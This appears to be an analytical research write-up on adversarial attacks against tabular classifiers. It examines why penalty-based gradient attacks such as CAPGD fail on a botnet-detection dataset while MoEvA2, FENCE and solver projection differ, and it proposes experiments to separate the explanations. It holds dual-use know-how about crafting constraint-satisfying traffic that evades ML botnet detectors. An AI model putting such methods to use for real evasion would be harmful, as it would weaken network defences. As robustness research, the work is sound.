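CAPGD succeeded on many credit and phishing rows but on no botnet rows. LowProFool, a gradient attack that ignores relations between features, failed there too, although Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 20,000 updates. The only gradient attack known to have succeeded there, FENCE, uses no penalties. The proposed explanations predict different results for this dataset:

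| Explanation | Expected result on the botnet data |
|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Rows stay invalid in long runs, because steps that fix one constraint break another |
| Poor step sizes | Adaptive steps produce some valid adversarial examples |
| Weights all too small | Rows fool the model but stay invalid |
| Weights all too large | Rows are valid but don't fool the model |
| Overshooting | Rows stay slightly invalid, whatever the length of the run |
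| Rounding | Rows are valid before rounding and invalid afterwards |

In 2021, adding the penalties cut the share of rows that fooled the model from 100% to 17.57% but made no rows valid. More than 82% of the rows were therefore invalid and also failed to fool the model. This result fits neither of the two predictions about weights, although a mixture of weights, some too large and some too small, could produce it.

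Rounding is also unlikely to be the whole cause. The credit data contain whole-number features too, yet 61.68% of the credit rows that constrained PGD produced were valid. Unless Simonetto and colleagues treated the two datasets differently, their program either handled whole numbers adequately or didn't check for them.

### How the botnet constraints fit together

The two kinds of botnet constraint described in TabularBench's documentation are a ban on removing connections and limits of network communication, such as the maximum packet size. The ban and the packet-size limit are both inequalities.

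The published totals suggest a regular structure, although they only separate linear constraints from non-linear ones, not equalities from inequalities. The 756 features divide evenly into 18 port groups of 42, each with 24 mutable features. The 34 non-linear constraints would match one packet-size limit for each direction of traffic on the 17 named ports. The 326 linear constraints would fit 18 rules within each of the 18 groups, plus two that link the groups. If so, most of the 360 constraints share features with at most about 20 others. The two linking rules could be equalities between totals, which would be especially hard for a gradient attack to satisfy because a change in any group could break them.

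Inequalities can also be hard to satisfy if the original row lies on their boundary, as many botnet rows probably do. If a port has no traffic in a given minute, its minimum, maximum and total are all zero. If it has one connection, the minimum and maximum are equal. Because the attacker can't remove connections, lowering a connection count by any amount breaks a constraint.

Suppose the minimum and maximum are initially equal for bytes, packets and duration in all 18 groups, which makes 54 pairs. If a signed step moves each feature up or down at random by the same amount, a pair breaks its rule only when the minimum rises and the maximum falls, which has a one-in-four chance of happening. The probability that all 54 pairs stay valid is 0.75⁵⁴, or about one in 5.6 million. Real gradients aren't random, but the calculation shows how plain PGD could fail on every row.

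The penalties then push broken pairs back towards validity, but a row is valid only if all its constraints hold. If each of the 360 constraints held on 98% of rows, independently of the others, fewer than one row in 1,000 would be valid. The expected number of valid rows among the 389 botnet rows would be 0.3. A validity rate of zero could therefore mean that the penalties almost work, or that rows break hundreds of constraints badly. The published rates don't show which, because they record only whether each row passed.

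### What the solver result means

Simonetto and colleagues applied the Gurobi solver to the output of plain PGD, and it found a valid row for every botnet example. This success means little by itself, since the original row is always a valid solution within the budget. The solver usually found nothing on the credit data, so it must have missed valid solutions there, probably because of the non-linear constraints.

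None of the corrected botnet rows fooled the model. Valid adversarial examples did exist, since MoEvA2 found them for all 389 rows within the same budget. The solver missed them because it searched for a valid row close to PGD's result without considering the model's loss.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only constraint is a ≤ b, the original row is (0.30, 0.30), the budget is 0.2, and the loss gradient is (0.8, −0.6) everywhere. The attack steps 0.2 along the gradient, then moves to the nearest valid row.

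| Stage | a | b | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.200 |
| After moving to the nearest valid row | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| After seven rounds of both operations | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.028 |

The correction removes 98% of the gain because most of the step led straight out of the valid region. But if the attack continues from the corrected row, it moves along the edge of that region and gains seven times as much. If fooling the model required a gain of 0.02, correcting once at the end would fail, but correcting after every step would succeed. The solver result is therefore evidence against correcting plain PGD's output once, but not against exact correction in general.

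Exact correction is feasible for linear constraints. Each linear inequality allows the rows on one side of a flat boundary, and the rows that satisfy all of them form a convex region. The budget is convex too. For any invalid row x, there is exactly one nearest valid row z within the budget, and a solver can find it by minimising

‖z − x‖² subject to Az ≤ b and ‖z − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where x₀ is the original row and each line of Az ≤ b is one constraint. An equality becomes two inequalities. The packet-size limits also fit this form if the user writes them with multiplication.

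Whole-number counts make the set of valid rows non-convex, since 3 and 4 connections are possible but 3.5 are not. The nearest valid row may therefore not be unique, and rounding the solver's answer can make it invalid. For example, if the limit is 1,500 bytes per packet, 3,600 bytes in 2.4 packets is exactly at the limit. Rounding down to 2 packets raises the average to 1,800 and breaks the limit, while rounding up to 3 keeps the row valid. A solver can instead treat the counts as whole numbers, but this makes the problem harder and usually slower to solve. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves the row very little if a count has a large range. For a count that runs from 0 to 1,000, it changes the scaled value by at most 0.0005.

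### CAPGD and MoEvA2 on five models

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD, alone and combined with MoEvA2, on five botnet models. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. CAPGD did not succeed on any botnet row, so the successes in the last four columns came from MoEvA2.

| Model | Before the attack | CAPGD | 50 generations of MoEvA2 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
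| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAPGD's failure against TabTransformer and STG is weak evidence about penalties, because MoEvA2 hardly succeeded against them either. These two models may have almost no valid adversarial examples within the budget. Its failure against the other three models is more informative, because valid adversarial examples existed for practically every row and CAPGD found none. Against TabNet, MoEvA2 found them within 50 generations.

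Removing the adaptive steps, the repair step or either starting point made no difference on any of the five models. Running CAPGD for 100 updates instead of 10 didn't improve the combined attack either. So the step-size explanation, which accounts well for the 2024 phishing results, does not apply to this dataset.

Gradient attacks can succeed despite linear constraints. On the intensive-care data, which have 30 of them, CAPGD cut TabNet's robust accuracy from 79.7% to 10.2%. The botnet data have twelve times as many constraints, but the two datasets also differ in their features, the models trained on them and how close the original rows lie to the constraint boundaries.

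Another result from the same comparison suggests that changing too many features at once is part of the problem. BF\*, a search that builds up an attack from individual allowed changes, has no information about relations between features, yet it reduced TabNet's robust accuracy on the botnet data from 96.1% to 13.0%. Every successful attack had to satisfy all the constraints. BF\* probably succeeded by leaving most features alone. A gradient attack can move all 432 mutable features in a single update, and even small changes can break a constraint that the original input only just satisfies. But BF\* did much worse on the other models. RLN's accuracy fell only to 97.5%, and VIME's didn't fall at all.

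### The same penalties without their gradients

MoEvA2 calculates the same penalties as constrained PGD but uses only their values. In each generation, it combines and mutates candidates, then scores each new one on three objectives: the model's probability for the malicious class, the distance from the original row and the sum of the penalties. It gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on all three objectives. A valid row that doesn't yet fool the model can therefore survive alongside an invalid row that does, and later generations can combine the two.

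This lets MoEvA2 avoid several of the difficulties that constrained PGD faces. It is unaffected when two penalties have opposed gradients, or when a gradient is the same size for small and large violations. The balance between the penalties also matters less. With positive weights, the weighted sum is zero only if every penalty is zero, so the weights can affect which invalid rows survive but not which rows count as valid.

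MoEvA2's success shows that the penalties measure violations well enough. It doesn't show which problem with their gradients stops constrained PGD, because conflict, overshooting and poor weights would all disappear when an attack stops following gradients. The penalties may also contribute little to MoEvA2's success. It starts from copies of a valid row, and its mutations respect immutable features and limits, so it might keep many rows valid with only a pass-or-fail check. Replacing the graded penalties with such a check would show how much measuring the size of violations helps.

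The published runs suggest that MoEvA2's main difficulty on the botnet data was fooling the model, not satisfying the constraints. In 2021, it succeeded on 12.92% of rows after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues chose the longer run because, in a trial, the model's probability for the malicious class was falling after 100 generations but had not reached the threshold. Against a random forest, MoEvA2 found a row that satisfied the constraints for every botnet example, but it found one that fooled the model for only 7.62% of examples and one that did both for 5.41%.

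MoEvA2 also used more compute than the gradient attacks. In 2024, it ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates each, or 10,000 candidates per row, while CAPGD made ten updates from each of two starting points. MoEvA2 took 98 to 157 seconds per botnet model, and CAPGD took 4 to 9. More compute alone probably wouldn't make the gradient attacks succeed, since constrained PGD had no success in 2021 even with 2,000 updates.

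MoEvA2 also failed on the botnet data once Simonetto and colleagues added engineered constraints as a defence, with its success rate falling from 100% to 0%. Each of these constraints ties a new yes-or-no feature to two existing ones. By their formula, the defence adds 171 constraints to the botnet data and only 10 to the credit data, where MoEvA2 still succeeded on most rows. When the new feature is a valid yes or no, the penalty for its constraint is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't indicate how close a row is to validity. But the defence also involved training a new model on the extra features, and that model may have been harder to attack.

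### A gradient attack that keeps every row valid

The best evidence that gradients can work on this data comes from FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea built for the same 756 features. FENCE uses the gradient to decide what to change but never asks a penalty to restore validity. Each iteration works roughly as follows:

1. Find the mutable feature with the largest gradient, and identify its port.
2. Add a fixed number of connections on that port, if the gradient favours it.
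3. Use the gradient to choose the number of packets, then set the bytes and duration within the limits for that many packets.
4. Recalculate the port's totals, minimums and maximums.
5. If the row is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.

Adding one TCP connection can change ten features of sent traffic: the number of TCP connections, and the total, minimum and maximum for each of bytes, packets and duration. FENCE changes these features together, as happens in real traffic, whereas constrained PGD changes each one separately.

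At an L2 distance of 16, FENCE succeeded on 99% of rows. A version that chose features at random did poorly, so the loss gradient was a useful guide. On average, FENCE changed features on at most three ports, and on only one at distances above 12.

However, FENCE had to move rows a long way to evade the model. At a distance of 8, the model still ranked a botnet row above a benign one 93% of the time, compared with 98% before the attack. The figure fell to 77% at a distance of 10 and 12% at 12. The main 2021 experiment allowed a distance of 4, and the 2024 experiments allowed 0.5. Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a different network, and their distances may be on a different scale. FENCE's update rules were written for its own list of dependencies, so the rows it produces might not all pass the later list of 360 constraints. A fair comparison would run FENCE against the 2021 network with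 the same distance limit and constraint checker.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

TabNet would be a good model for further tests, because MoEvA2 solves nearly every row against it within 50 generations and CAPGD solves none. Simonetto and colleagues provide pre-trained models with TabularBench, which can already compute each constraint's violation and its gradient.

| Experiment | Informative result |
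|---|---|
| Record every constraint's violation after each update | Tiny violations that come and go suggest overshooting; large, lasting ones suggest conflict or poor weights |
| Record the angles between the gradients at the same updates | Conflict is a likely cause if constraints stay broken mainly when other gradients oppose theirs |
| Adjust each penalty weight during the attack | More valid adversarial examples with the same steps suggest that the fixed weights were at fault |
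| Project onto the constraints after every step | Success would show that the loss gradient is good enough and the penalties are the weak part |
| Check validity before and after rounding | Rows that pass only before rounding show how much damage rounding does |
| Let the attack change only a few features | More valid rows would suggest that it normally changes too many |

Neither the 2021 paper nor *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports the angles, adjustable weights or validity before and after rounding for the botnet data. Projection has the most evidence so far, but only from partial tests. The 2021 solver corrected plain PGD's output once, at the end, and failed. FENCE keeps rows valid throughout, but with hand-written updates instead of a general projection. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, also projects only after the gradient attack finishes, but it succeeded on most rows of other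 datasets.

Djilani and colleagues considered CaFA for their study but judged it unusable on datasets with too many constraints, because it relies on the program FastADC to mine them. That objection need not apply to the botnet data, because its constraints are already written down and an experimenter could pass them directly to a solver.

The projection test should use the constraints' exact form, enforce whole-number types and start each new step from the corrected row. If it succeeded against TabNet, an experimenter could put the penalties back one group at a time to find where the attack starts to fail. If it failed even with many updates and several starting points, the penalties could not be the only problem, and the experimenter would next examine whether the model's loss gradient has any useful direction along the edge of the valid region.
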